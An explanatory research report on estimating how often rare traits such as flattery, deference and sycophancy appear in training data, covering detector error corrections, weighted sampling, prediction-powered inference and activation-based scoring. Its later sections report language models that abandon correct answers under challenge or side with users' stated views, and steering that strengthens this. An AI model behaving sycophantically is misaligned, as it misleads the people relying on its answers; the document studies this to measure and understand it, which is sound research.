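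Annotators agreed well on whether a text contained the variety (a kappa of 0.75) and whether a native speaker had written it (0.62), but their agreement on whether it reinforced stereotypes was no better than chance (−0.02). Deas and colleagues expected people's views to differ on stereotyping, but their figure for it, 24.5% of the texts in C4, still depends as much on who the annotators were as on what the corpus contains.

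A study of deference would need the same two kinds of judgement, because a sketch that mocks a grovelling butler may teach a model something different from a real exchange in which someone defers.

### Where classifiers go wrong

A classifier can fail when its training texts differ from the corpus, as happened with the one trained on tweets. The DCLM filter learned largely from chat data, which carry the same risk. A deference classifier trained on assistants' replies would learn from apologies and thanks. On the web, it would probably find pasted chat transcripts and polite customer service but miss a forum user who writes "ok, deleted it". Penedo and colleagues avoided this problem by having Llama label pages from the corpus itself.

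Long documents cause a different problem, because small models can process only a limited amount of text at once. Hugging Face's code for the FineWeb-Edu classifier cuts off whatever doesn't fit. Large annotators can have limits too. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), which applied the same method to German, the annotator received at most the first 4,096 tokens of each page. That covers most web pages but less than 4% of an average Project Gutenberg book in Dolma. Truncation is especially likely to remove examples of deference, because arguments often appear in the comments below an article.

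Splitting documents into smaller pieces helps classifiers tag them. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) describes a classifier that labels each line separately to remove low-quality text. For deference, the pieces would have to be long enough to include the preceding turns, which takes more compute.

A classifier may also learn to detect something that merely accompanies the trait. Hugging Face warns that its classifier may favour text that looks academic. For deference, the likeliest substitute is warmth, because most deferential replies from chat assistants are also warm. Suppose a classifier flags replies at these rates, which are invented:

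| Reply | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Warm and gives way | 90% |
| Warm but holds firm | 50% |
| Curt but gives way | 20% |
| Curt and holds firm | 2% |

If a classifier tags 90% of warm deferential replies but only 20% of other deferential replies, its sensitivity is 83% on test data where 90% of deferential replies are warm (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2). On a forum where only 30% of them are warm, its sensitivity falls to 41%. Researchers can detect this by collecting test examples of all four combinations of deference and warmth and reporting the results separately, because the drop would not show up in a single accuracy figure from chat data.

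Errors are hardest to notice when the annotator shares them with the model under study. A language model trained to be agreeable may classify deference as ordinary courtesy and leave it unlabelled. If researchers use that model to label both the corpus and an assistant's replies, it will undercount deference in both, and the two figures may match only for that reason. Gandhi and colleagues' study may have a milder version of this problem. Their annotator and the model that showed the most verification and backtracking are both Qwen models, so the annotator may detect these habits more easily when they are expressed in Qwen's style.

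Relabelling a few thousand documents with another company's model would be a cheap test, but not a conclusive one. Different companies' models learn from much of the same web text and can make the same mistakes, as Jain and colleagues' two judge models evidently did. People don't share that training, so even a few hundred human labels can reveal errors that a second model would repeat.

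## How is the share corrected when the trait is rare and the detector errs?

Researchers who know how often a classifier errs can correct the share of text it flags. The arithmetic is simple and works well for common traits. But when a trait appears in only one passage in a thousand, a small error in the estimated false-positive rate can be larger than the trait's true share. The remedies mostly consist of choosing carefully which texts people should label.

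### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A detector flags some passages rightly and others wrongly. If π is the true share of passages with the trait, then

flagged share = sensitivity × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The flagged share would equal the false-positive rate if no passage had the trait, and the sensitivity if every passage had it. The formula calculates how far the observed share lies between those two values.

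Suppose that 0.1% of the passages in a corpus flatter someone, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million passages it would do the following:

| | Passages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 1,000 | 900 |
| Not flattering | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

The flagged share is 1.089%, about eleven times the true share, and precision is only about 8%. The correction recovers the true share: (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%.

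The same detector would need no correction for a trait found in 9.1% of passages, because its misses and false positives would cancel out. It overestimates the share of rarer traits and underestimates the share of more common ones.

### Why the correction can fail

The example works because we know that the false-positive rate is exactly 1%. In practice, researchers estimate it by labelling passages without the trait and counting how many the detector flags. With 1,000 such passages, the estimate has a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. That is three times the prevalence they are looking for. All three results below would be unremarkable:

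| False positives in 1,000 passages | Estimated false-positive rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.7% | 0.44% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 13 | 1.3% | −0.24% |

When the correction gives a negative share, researchers usually replace it with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when correcting verdicts from GPT-5.4, which judged whether points made by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%, so any flagged share below 3.2% becomes zero. That rate is based on only three errors, so the true rate could easily be from about 1% to 9%. A corrected share of zero would therefore be weak evidence that similar pairs were absent.

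Sensitivity matters much less for rare traits. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. They give an approximate variance for the corrected share:

[Var(flagged share) + π² Var(sensitivity) + (1 − π)² Var(false-positive rate)] / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)²

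When π is 0.001, the formula multiplies the variance of the sensitivity by a millionth and leaves the variance of the false-positive rate almost unchanged. Estimating the flattery detector's sensitivity from 100 flattering passages would add an error of about 0.003 percentage points to the corrected share. Estimating its false-positive rate from 1,000 passages would add about 0.35 points, roughly a hundred times as much.

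Dobi and colleagues also calculate what happens without a correction. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content would report 0.19%, almost double the true share. If it caught only 50%, it would report 0.15%. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling instructions mainly to avoid false positives. As a rule of thumb, it applies the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share. For the flattery detector that ratio is more than nine-tenths, so the correction is badly needed, but it is also least reliable when the ratio is this high.

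Labelling more passages without flattery makes the corrected share more precise, but only slowly. Researchers would need to label about 310,000 such passages to bring the standard error down to 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of the prevalence. They could get the same precision without the detector by labelling 25,000 random passages, of which about 25 would contain flattery.

The correction can also fail because a detector flags too little. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the automatic checks on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The check that decided whether a conversation had failed flagged none of 100 conversations, while people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check missed them because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and was not connected to the quality scores. When the flagged share is zero, the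 Rogan-Gladen formula gives zero or less, whatever the sensitivity. A detector that relies on wording would have a similar problem with silent deference.

Even when a weak detector flags some conversations, the corrected share depends heavily on its error rates. If the detector flags 10% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 0.20, the corrected share is 50% with no false positives and 33% with a false-positive rate of 5%.

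### Correcting within a smaller group

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, dealt with a trait of almost exactly the rarity in our example. They wanted to know how many of 5,018,079 police reports on Texas road crashes mentioned that someone involved was pregnant. They proceeded in four steps:

1. A keyword search picked out 6,840 reports, or 0.136%.
2. A classifier read all 6,840 and confirmed 5,333 of them.
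3. People labelled a sample of the 6,840 without seeing the classifier's answers, and the researchers applied the Rogan-Gladen correction within this group.
4. The classifier read 499,306 random reports from the remainder, people checked its positive and borderline cases, and the researchers scaled up the result to estimate what the keyword search had missed.

The total was 5,467 reports (95% range 5,306 to 5,577), or about 1.09 per 1,000. The keyword search had missed only about 130 of them.

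The correction works in step 3 because about 78% of the reports in that group mention a pregnancy, so an error of 0.3 points in the false-positive rate would barely change the estimate. Rafe and Das say that applying the formula to all five million reports would have been invalid, because false positives would outnumber real cases unless the specificity were nearly perfect.

Their labelled sample contained no false positives, so they estimated the false-positive rate with a probability distribution that allows for small positive rates. A standard resampling method would have given a rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty, which is a common mistake with small samples. The difference matters a lot for rare traits, because finding no false positives in 1,000 passages is still consistent with a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

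Pregnancy suits this method unusually well because it is hard to mention without a few obvious words. The fragment "pregnan" alone matched 5,318 reports. A keyword search for deference would miss most cases, so nearly all of them would have to be found in step 4, where people check only the reports that the classifier scores as positive or borderline. If the classifier overlooked curt deference, the total would be too low and the checks would not reveal the error.

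### Labelling more texts where the trait is likely

Researchers can give each text a known chance of selection instead of splitting texts into two groups. They set the chance higher for texts that are likely to show the trait, based on a score that takes little compute. They then weight each labelled text by the inverse of its chance, so a text with a 1-in-100 chance of selection counts as 100 texts. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

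In this invented example, a corpus has a million passages, 1,000 of them flattering, and a small classifier has scored them all. People label 14,000 of the passages.

| Cheap score | Passages | Labelled | Weight | Flattering passages found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 120 | 600 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Low | 900,000 | 9,000 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
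| All | 1,000,000 | 14,000 | | 131 | 1,000 |

The unweighted share of labelled passages with the trait is 131 / 14,000, or 0.94%, but weighting the passages gives the correct estimate of 0.1%. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 14% of its value, compared with 27% for 14,000 passages chosen at random. Random sampling would need about 48,000 labels to reach 14%.

The estimate still depends heavily on the one flattering passage found in the low group, which counts for 100. If the labellers had found none there, the estimate would be 900, and with three it would be 1,200. Labelling nothing in the low group would leave out a tenth of the flattery, even though the estimate would look steadier.

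Pinterest's system works on the same principle. Each day it draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection depends on how many views it received and on a risk score from the company's safety models. A large language model labels the sampled items, and the researchers reweight the results to represent all views. For three kinds of content, using the risk score made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times higher than with sampling by views alone. Weighting by views makes sense because Pinterest wants to know what its users saw. For a training corpus, the equivalent would be weighting each document by its length and by how many times the training run repeated it.

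The risk score doesn't have to be accurate, because it only decides which items to label. Dobi and colleagues tested this by degrading the score in a simulation. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the range of the estimates grew by 27% with a moderately degraded score and by 63% with a badly degraded one.

Favoring high-scoring items too strongly when sampling makes the estimates less precise. In another simulation, with 10,000 labels and a prevalence of about 0.5%, choosing items in proportion to views multiplied by the score narrowed the range of estimates by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power increased the share of violations in the sample to 20%, but made the range 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few low-scoring items with enormous weights dominated each estimate, so the 10,000 labels provided only about as much information as 100.

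Weighting corrects for how researchers chose the sample, but not for wrong labels. Dobi and colleagues therefore have people check a random part of each day's sample. They warn against measuring error rates on a convenient set of test cases, because the content that most people see, or that scores as risky, may also be the hardest to label. Error rates also depend on the language model. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 percentage points fewer violations than a single human reviewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 points more. Anyone who labeled two corpora with different models could mistake a difference between the models for a difference in the text.

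### Using predictions for every text

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes a more direct route. Researchers run the detector on the whole corpus, label a random sample by hand, and see how far the detector's share was off in that sample. They then subtract the difference:

estimate = flagged share in the corpus − (flagged share in the sample − labelled share in the sample)

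In the flattery example, suppose people label 20,000 random passages and find 20 flattering ones, while the detector flags 218 of the same passages. The detector overstates the share by 198 / 20,000, or 0.99 percentage points. Subtracting this from the detector's corpus-wide share of 1.089% gives an estimate of about 0.1%. This method doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

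The method can be used with a poor detector because it makes no assumptions about why or where the detector errs. According to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), it and related methods depend only on knowing each text's chance of being in the labelled sample.

A poor detector can make the estimate less precise, though. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of several correction methods and proves that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the detector is perfect. The table applies the paper's formulas to our example, assuming the corpus is very large, except in the last row, which uses the ordinary formula for sampling two groups separately.

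| How researchers use 20,000 human labels | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.079 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.071 |
| Labels from a random sample, ignoring the detector | 0.022 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.022 |
| 10,000 labels for flagged passages and 10,000 for the rest | 0.010 |

The first two methods typically produce errors more than three times as large as those from ignoring the detector. The random sample contains about 20 flattering passages, a number that typically varies by four or five from one sample to another. It also contains about 200 false positives, which vary by about 14, and both methods add this variation to the estimate.

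The tuned version, PPI++, solves this by multiplying the detector's contribution by a number chosen to minimize the variance. For this detector the best multiplier is about 0.08, so PPI++ gives it little weight and improves precision only as much as 8% more labels would. If the detector's false-positive rate were 0.01% instead of 1%, PPI++ would improve precision as much as having five times as many labels.

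The last row uses the same detector more effectively, to choose which passages people read. This halves the standard error even though only 8% of flagged passages are flattering. But people would find only about one flattering passage among the 10,000 unflagged ones, so the uncertainty would be lopsided and a symmetrical range around the estimate would be misleading.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on more common outcomes, in simulations where the true share ran from 10% to 90% and the judge was right 60% to 80% of the time. PPI++ gave ranges 35–55% narrower than those from plain prediction-powered inference. With the least accurate judge, the Rogan-Gladen ranges were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

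They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. With human labels for a random tenth of 414 to 494 comparisons, PPI++ gave 90% ranges about 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan-Gladen ranges were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost uninformative. These results clearly favour PPI++, but they provide little evidence about how reliable any of these ranges would be at a prevalence of 0.1%.

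Researchers can also combine predictions with weighted sampling. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) describe a method that repeatedly picks the next text to label, favouring those where the model is most uncertain, and updates the model as labels arrive. It predicts a label for every remaining text, then adds a correction equal to the latest prediction error divided by that text's chance of selection. On eight datasets, the method usually beat an earlier one that had to accept or skip texts in a fixed order, though simpler methods sometimes did better. They also found that their basic variance formula could make ranges too narrow when there were few labels, so they added a correction to the formula. This matters especially for rare traits, because thousands of labels may include only a handful of positives.

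### Errors in the human labels

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an annotator who wrongly marked one harmless passage in 1,000 as flattering would roughly double the estimate. This is fairly easy to fix, because there are few enough positives for a second person to reread them all.

Missed cases are harder to fix because they lie among the thousands of passages that nobody marked. People also miss more of what they're looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied this effect on a medical labelling platform where 20% of images showed a certain kind of abnormal blood cell. A more balanced mix of examples in the test items used for feedback reduced the number that annotators missed. A sample that contains more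 of the trait may also help annotators miss fewer cases, in addition to its statistical benefit.

Careful human readers also miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read 80 of the chatbot's conversations for defects. One marked 15 conversations and the other 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reader had missed a real defect.

### Error rates that differ between sources

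The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the detector has the same error rates in the corpus as in the labelled texts used to measure them. When the trait is rare, a small difference in these rates is enough to spoil the estimate. Suppose forums and fiction both contain 0.1% flattery, but the detector's false-positive rate is 1% on forums and 1.3% on fiction, where characters often compliment each other. The detector would flag 1.39% of the fiction. A researcher who corrected this with the forum rate would get 0.44% and conclude that fiction contained more than four times as much flattery as forums.

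In *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data*, Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues (2026) used the weather, time of day and other details in crash records to estimate what share of crashes involved animals. When they tested the Rogan-Gladen formula on records from the same source as the training data, at shares from 2% to 20%, its average error was only 0.08 percentage points. Estimates were much less reliable when they trained a classifier on three states and used it on a fourth. The estimate for Colorado was 3.6%, close to the true 3.8%, but the estimates for Iowa were 1% to 3% when the true share was 14%, and the estimate for Illinois was almost zero when the true share was 5.3%.

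The classifier still ranked crashes in the new states very well by how likely they were to involve an animal. In Illinois, though, it scored nearly all crashes so low that the best threshold was 0.017, while the rule for setting the threshold had chosen 0.41. Part of the difficulty may be that the states define animal crashes differently. These are crash records rather than text, but the same problem could arise in a corpus. If a detector ranks the flattering passages at the top in a new source, researchers may reasonably think it works there, even though its error rates are quite different.

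The correction can reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions from an exam-style benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table shows the results when another model, Mistral Large, marked the answers.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% range |
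|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Mistral Large graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. Using one set of error rates for both models made the wrong answer more extreme, with a range too narrow to show that it was wrong. Using separate rates avoided this false precision, but the range was too wide to be useful. PPI++ estimated the direction correctly, but its range did not include the true value.

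Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus one for each source, with its uncertainty. This score equals sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, so 0 means that the detector is no better than guessing. Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Even when the scores are similar, the comparison can still be wrong. On mathematics questions, Gemma and Qwen were almost equally accurate, and the difference between Mistral Large's scores on their answers was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind.

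Differences between sources matter less if researchers only want one figure for a whole corpus. A random sample of the corpus contains forums, fiction and everything else in the right proportions, so prediction-powered inference gives the right average even if the detector is worse on some sources. To compare forums with fiction, or one trait with another, researchers need a separate labelled sample for each.

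### AI-written pages before and after ChatGPT

The false-positive rate is much easier to measure when there is a body of text that almost certainly lacks the trait. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, had such text in web pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 in all. They ran Open Pangram, a small open model that scores text for signs of AI authorship from 0 to 1, and flagged pages that scored at least 0.2.

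The model flagged 1.09% of .com pages in early 2021 and 9.35% in early 2026. Some text generators existed in 2021, so a few of the early pages may have been machine-written. The early figure is therefore an upper bound on the false-positive rate at that time, about 1.09%, give or take 0.1 points for sampling error. Pew's researchers also interpret it as mostly false positives, partly because Pangram's commercial model found very little AI writing in the early crawls.

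We can put this rate into the Rogan-Gladen formula, but we also need the sensitivity, which the early pages can't provide. If the model caught every AI-written page, the corrected share for early 2026 would be

(0.0935 − 0.0109) / (1 − 0.0109) = 0.0835

or about 8.4%. With a sensitivity of 0.90 it would be 9.3%, and with 0.80 it would be 10.5%. A lower false-positive rate would also raise the estimate, so 8.4% is a minimum as long as the rate hasn't gone up since 2021. It might have. People may have picked up habits of style from chatbots, which would make their own writing look more like AI's.

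The other domains show why each source needs its own correction. The last two columns assume a sensitivity of 1, and negative results are set to zero.

| Domain | Flagged, early 2021 | Flagged, early 2026 | Corrected with its own 2021 rate | Corrected with the .com rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.09% | 9.35% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| .org | 0.83% | 4.59% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| .edu | 0.57% | 1.03% | 0.5% | 0 |
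| .gov | 0.41% | 0.76% | 0.4% | 0 |

Using the .com rate would reduce the estimated share of AI writing on university sites to zero. The .gov figures are too uncertain to rely on, because the model flagged only about two of 445 pages in early 2021 and about five of 669 in early 2026. The difference between .com and .edu is more reliable, because the .edu rate was also lower throughout 2021 and 2022.

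Most dispositions have no such period. People flattered each other and gave way in arguments long before the web existed, so no crawl is free of either. The stock phrases that chatbots use about themselves are a partial exception. Researchers could measure false positives by running a detector for chatbot self-description on text as old as the Pile, after deciding how to treat fictional robots that describe themselves. For deference, they could use text that cannot contain it, such as rainfall tables, but a low false-positive rate there would be weak evidence of a low rate on forum arguments.

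Bestvater and colleagues report two figures for July 2026 that have different denominators. About 10% of all pages in the snapshot showed signs of AI authorship, compared with 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The overall figure is lower because a crawl collects whatever is online at the time, including many pages from before 2022 that people must have written. If about 26% of the pages were new, and the detector flagged 35% of all new pages and 1% of old ones, it would flag about 10% overall.

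That 26% is only a rough guide, because 10–15% of pages carry a date in their code, and they aren't a random selection. The 35% applies only to dated pages. Pew Research Center notes that a separate study by Dolezal and colleagues, which used the Internet Archive, also found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites. The share would be closer to 10%, before any filtering, for a developer who trained a model on the whole July snapshot, and closer to 35% for one who added only recently published pages to an existing corpus.

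## Can a model's internal activations measure a trait in text?

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers called activations, with 4,096 numbers per token in Llama 3.1 8B. A trait such as sycophancy often corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations, so researchers can score a passage by how far its activations lie along that direction. The score can respond to wordings that nobody would think to search for. But it is harder to interpret than a yes-or-no label, because a text's format or subject can raise it as easily as the trait can.

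### From pairs of texts to a score

The method has four steps:

1. Build pairs of texts that differ only in the trait.
2. Run both texts in each pair through the model, subtract one set of activations from the other, and average the differences over all pairs. The average is the direction.
3. Add the direction to the model's activations while it writes, and check that the trait gets stronger. Researchers call this steering.
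4. Run new text through the model and measure how far its activations lie along the direction. This is the projection.

The pairs need to match closely because a trait accounts for very little of the activations. Jain and colleagues gave a small model the same situation under different sycophantic personas. The activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means identical direction, so nearly everything in them came from the situation. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's removes that shared content. A web page has no matching text to subtract, so its score also reflects its subject and style.

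Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues used such directions to score training data in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They compared each training answer with the answer the model would have given to the same prompt:

score = **v** · [**a**(*x*, *y*) − **a**(*x*, *y*′)]

Here **v** is the direction, *x* the prompt, *y* the training answer, *y*′ the model's own answer, and **a** the average activations. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the comparison helps because training on an answer close to what the model already writes changes the model little, however high the answer's projection. The paper also tests a simpler version that leaves out the model's own answer. This version scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for the full formula and 1,161 for influence functions. In tests on small datasets, half of which consisted of harmful or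 faulty examples, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially weakened the trait.

The simpler version makes more sense for measuring frequency, because a pretraining document has no prompt to answer and the goal is to find out what the document contains, not what the model would learn from it.

### Sycophancy in the training data of three models

Yang and colleagues used the simpler version in *Don't Blame The Preferences* to find out which stage of training contains the most sycophancy. They studied SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). After pretraining, all three went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and then preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

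The researchers built 450 contrast pairs from an existing set of multiple-choice questions. In one question, a language researcher gives his view of his field and asks whether the model agrees with a claim about it. The two texts in each pair differ only in the final letter, A or B, and one of these answers matches the user's view. The matching answer was A in exactly half the pairs, so that the direction wouldn't just encode a preference for one letter.

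They then scored each training text *x* as

*s*(*x*) = (**ā**(*x*) − **μ**) · **v̂**

where **ā**(*x*) is the text's average activations, **μ** is the average over all the texts they scored for that model, and **v̂** is the direction scaled to length 1. For conversations they averaged over the assistant's replies only, and for pretraining text over every token. They cut texts off at 1,024 tokens.

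In the results table, the upper tail is the share of texts that scored in the top 2.5% of all texts scored for that model.

| Model | Stage | Mean score | Upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Pretraining | −0.069 | 0.0% |
| | Mid-training | +0.020 | 1.0% |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | +0.025 | 3.2% |
| | Preference training | +0.025 | 6.8% |
| Olmo 3 | Pretraining | −0.077 | 0.0% |
| | Mid-training | −0.021 | 0.1% |
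| | Supervised fine-tuning | +0.052 | 6.2% |
| | Preference training | +0.066 | 5.5% |
| Tülu 3 | Pretraining (substitute text) | −0.034 | 0.0% |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | +0.014 | 3.4% |
| | Preference training | +0.001 | 3.0% |

Tülu 3 is built on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data are not public, so the researchers scored open web and mathematical text instead.

Fine-tuning and preference data score about the same on average, but the models train on far more fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues estimate that, counting repeats, SmolLM3 trains on 43 times as many examples in fine-tuning as in preference training, Olmo 3 on 17 times as many and Tülu 3 on 7 times as many. These ratios include examples that aren't sycophantic. Multiplying each stage's count by its upper-tail share gives ratios of about 20, 19 and 8 for high-scoring examples. The researchers count a preference pair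 as one example, although it contains two answers.

They also ran three sycophancy benchmarks on the models saved after each stage. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when challenged, the opinion test measures how often it sides with the user's stated view, and ELEPHANT measures sycophancy in advice.

| Benchmark | Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
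|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion test | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
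| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training plays a secondary role. The benchmarks support this conclusion fairly well for these models and tests, but the activation scores are much weaker evidence for it.

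### Why a score isn't a prevalence

Zero is the average score of the texts in the researchers' sample, which is very different from the average across the training data. Pretraining text makes up about 17% of the Olmo 3 sample but well over 90% of the tokens the model trained on. If the sample had matched the training proportions, zero would be close to the pretraining average and the fine-tuning data would look extreme. A negative score therefore doesn't mean a text is blunt or independent-minded.

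The upper tail has a similar problem, because it contains 2.5% of the sample by definition, whether one text in ten is sycophantic or one in ten thousand. The researchers also took up to 400 examples from each post-training dataset, whatever its size, so multi-turn conversations make up half of the Olmo 3 preference sample but only 4% of the full preference data. Weighting the four kinds of preference data by size would raise the share that falls in the upper tail from 5.5% to about 6.8%.

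The 0.0% for pretraining text is surprising, because thousands of web pages would be expected to contain some flattery or undue agreement. Averaging scores over a page hides short passages. If a 100-token comment scores 0.2 higher than the rest of a 1,000-token page, it raises the page's score by only 0.02. Scores also vary more for short texts, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that answers of one or two tokens get extreme scores.

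A text's format probably affects its score too. FLAN, a collection of short instruction tasks, appears in Olmo 3's data both as chat and as plain text. The chat version averages +0.122, with 23.8% in the upper tail, while the plain-text version averages −0.032, with 0.0% in the tail. The samples differ and the chat scores leave out the user's words, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. But the gap is about as large as the one between Olmo 3's fine-tuning and pretraining data.

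Subtracting **μ** can't remove this difference because it lowers every score by the same amount. Yang and colleagues also calculated a version with neutral reference texts, which shifts each format by a different constant. The comparison between pretraining and fine-tuning therefore depends partly on which baseline they choose.

Chat formatting can't be the whole explanation, because the human Reddit replies that scored below pretraining text were also in chat format. The direction may partly track whether a text sounds like an AI assistant, which would raise the scores of fine-tuning data written by other models.

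### What the high-scoring texts contain

For Olmo 3, the three highest-scoring datasets consist of mathematics problems and Python exercises. WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, scores much lower. A typical high-scoring example for Tülu 3 has nothing sycophantic in it. It is a math problem about what Mr. Johnson will pay to take his three children to the pool, followed by the start of the calculation.

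Yang and colleagues noticed that the high-scoring datasets often contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", along with named people like Mr. Johnson. The low-scoring datasets are drier and more factual. The direction may therefore measure cheerfulness or a storytelling style as well as sycophancy.

It could also have picked up agreement in general. When the researchers steered strongly towards sycophancy, the models tended to choose "Agree" even when "Disagree" would have matched the user's stated view. Steering only the assistant's turn mostly removed this problem, but the steering effect that remained was small for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, and absent for Olmo 3.

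A second direction, built from 300 other questions, had a cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.96 with the first, so the result doesn't depend on the particular questions. Both sets used the same multiple-choice format, so this comparison doesn't show that the direction works on ordinary prose.

The researchers tested steering on open-ended answers, using 20 prompts in which a user seeks approval for a bad idea, weak work or a false belief. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for sycophancy.

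| Model | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 16.8 | 23.0 | 49.5 |
| Olmo 3 | 16.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
| Tülu 3 | 16.2 | 21.5 | 41.8 |

The direction clearly affects sycophancy in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3. Single random directions of the same strength changed the average rating by at most 7 points. The Olmo 3 scores have the weakest support, because adding the direction raised that model's rating by only 0.8 points, with a standard error of 3.4. Steering at a different layer raised it by 7.2 points, but the researchers had not used that layer to score the data.

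A direction that steers a model well may still be a poor measure of a trait in text. Steering shows that shifting activations along the direction can make a model more sycophantic, but many features of a text other than sycophancy could shift activations the same way.

The choice of checkpoint also affects how datasets rank. Yang and colleagues ranked the datasets twice, once using directions from the pretrained model and once using directions from the final model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 for Olmo 3 and 0.66 for SmolLM3, but only 0.18 for Tülu 3, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. Fine-tuning data scored higher than preference data with Tülu 3's final model, but lower with its pretrained model.

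Comparisons within a pair are more trustworthy because both answers share a prompt and a format. In the preference data, the preferred answer scored an average of 0.020 to 0.025 higher than the rejected one, and the difference was statistically clear for all three models. This is decent evidence that preference training slightly favours the direction, though the two answers can differ in length or tone.

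*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) shows that scores are hard to interpret even after a direction passes its tests. The paper compared two ways of training a model on false facts, using eight trait directions that had separated held-out examples perfectly. Sycophancy was the only trait that differed clearly between the two sets of training text for all seven facts. Even so, the researchers would not expect the same signal from text written differently.

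Yang and colleagues describe high projections as suggestive, not as proof of cause, and warn that three small models may not represent larger ones. They also note that stronger models wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Those models had been through preference training, so preferences may have contributed to the sycophancy indirectly.

### When the text contains no visible sycophancy

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about Olmo 3's preference training in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They measured how often the model abandoned a correct multiple-choice answer when challenged. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during this training, yet they found no explicit examples of the behaviour in the preference data.

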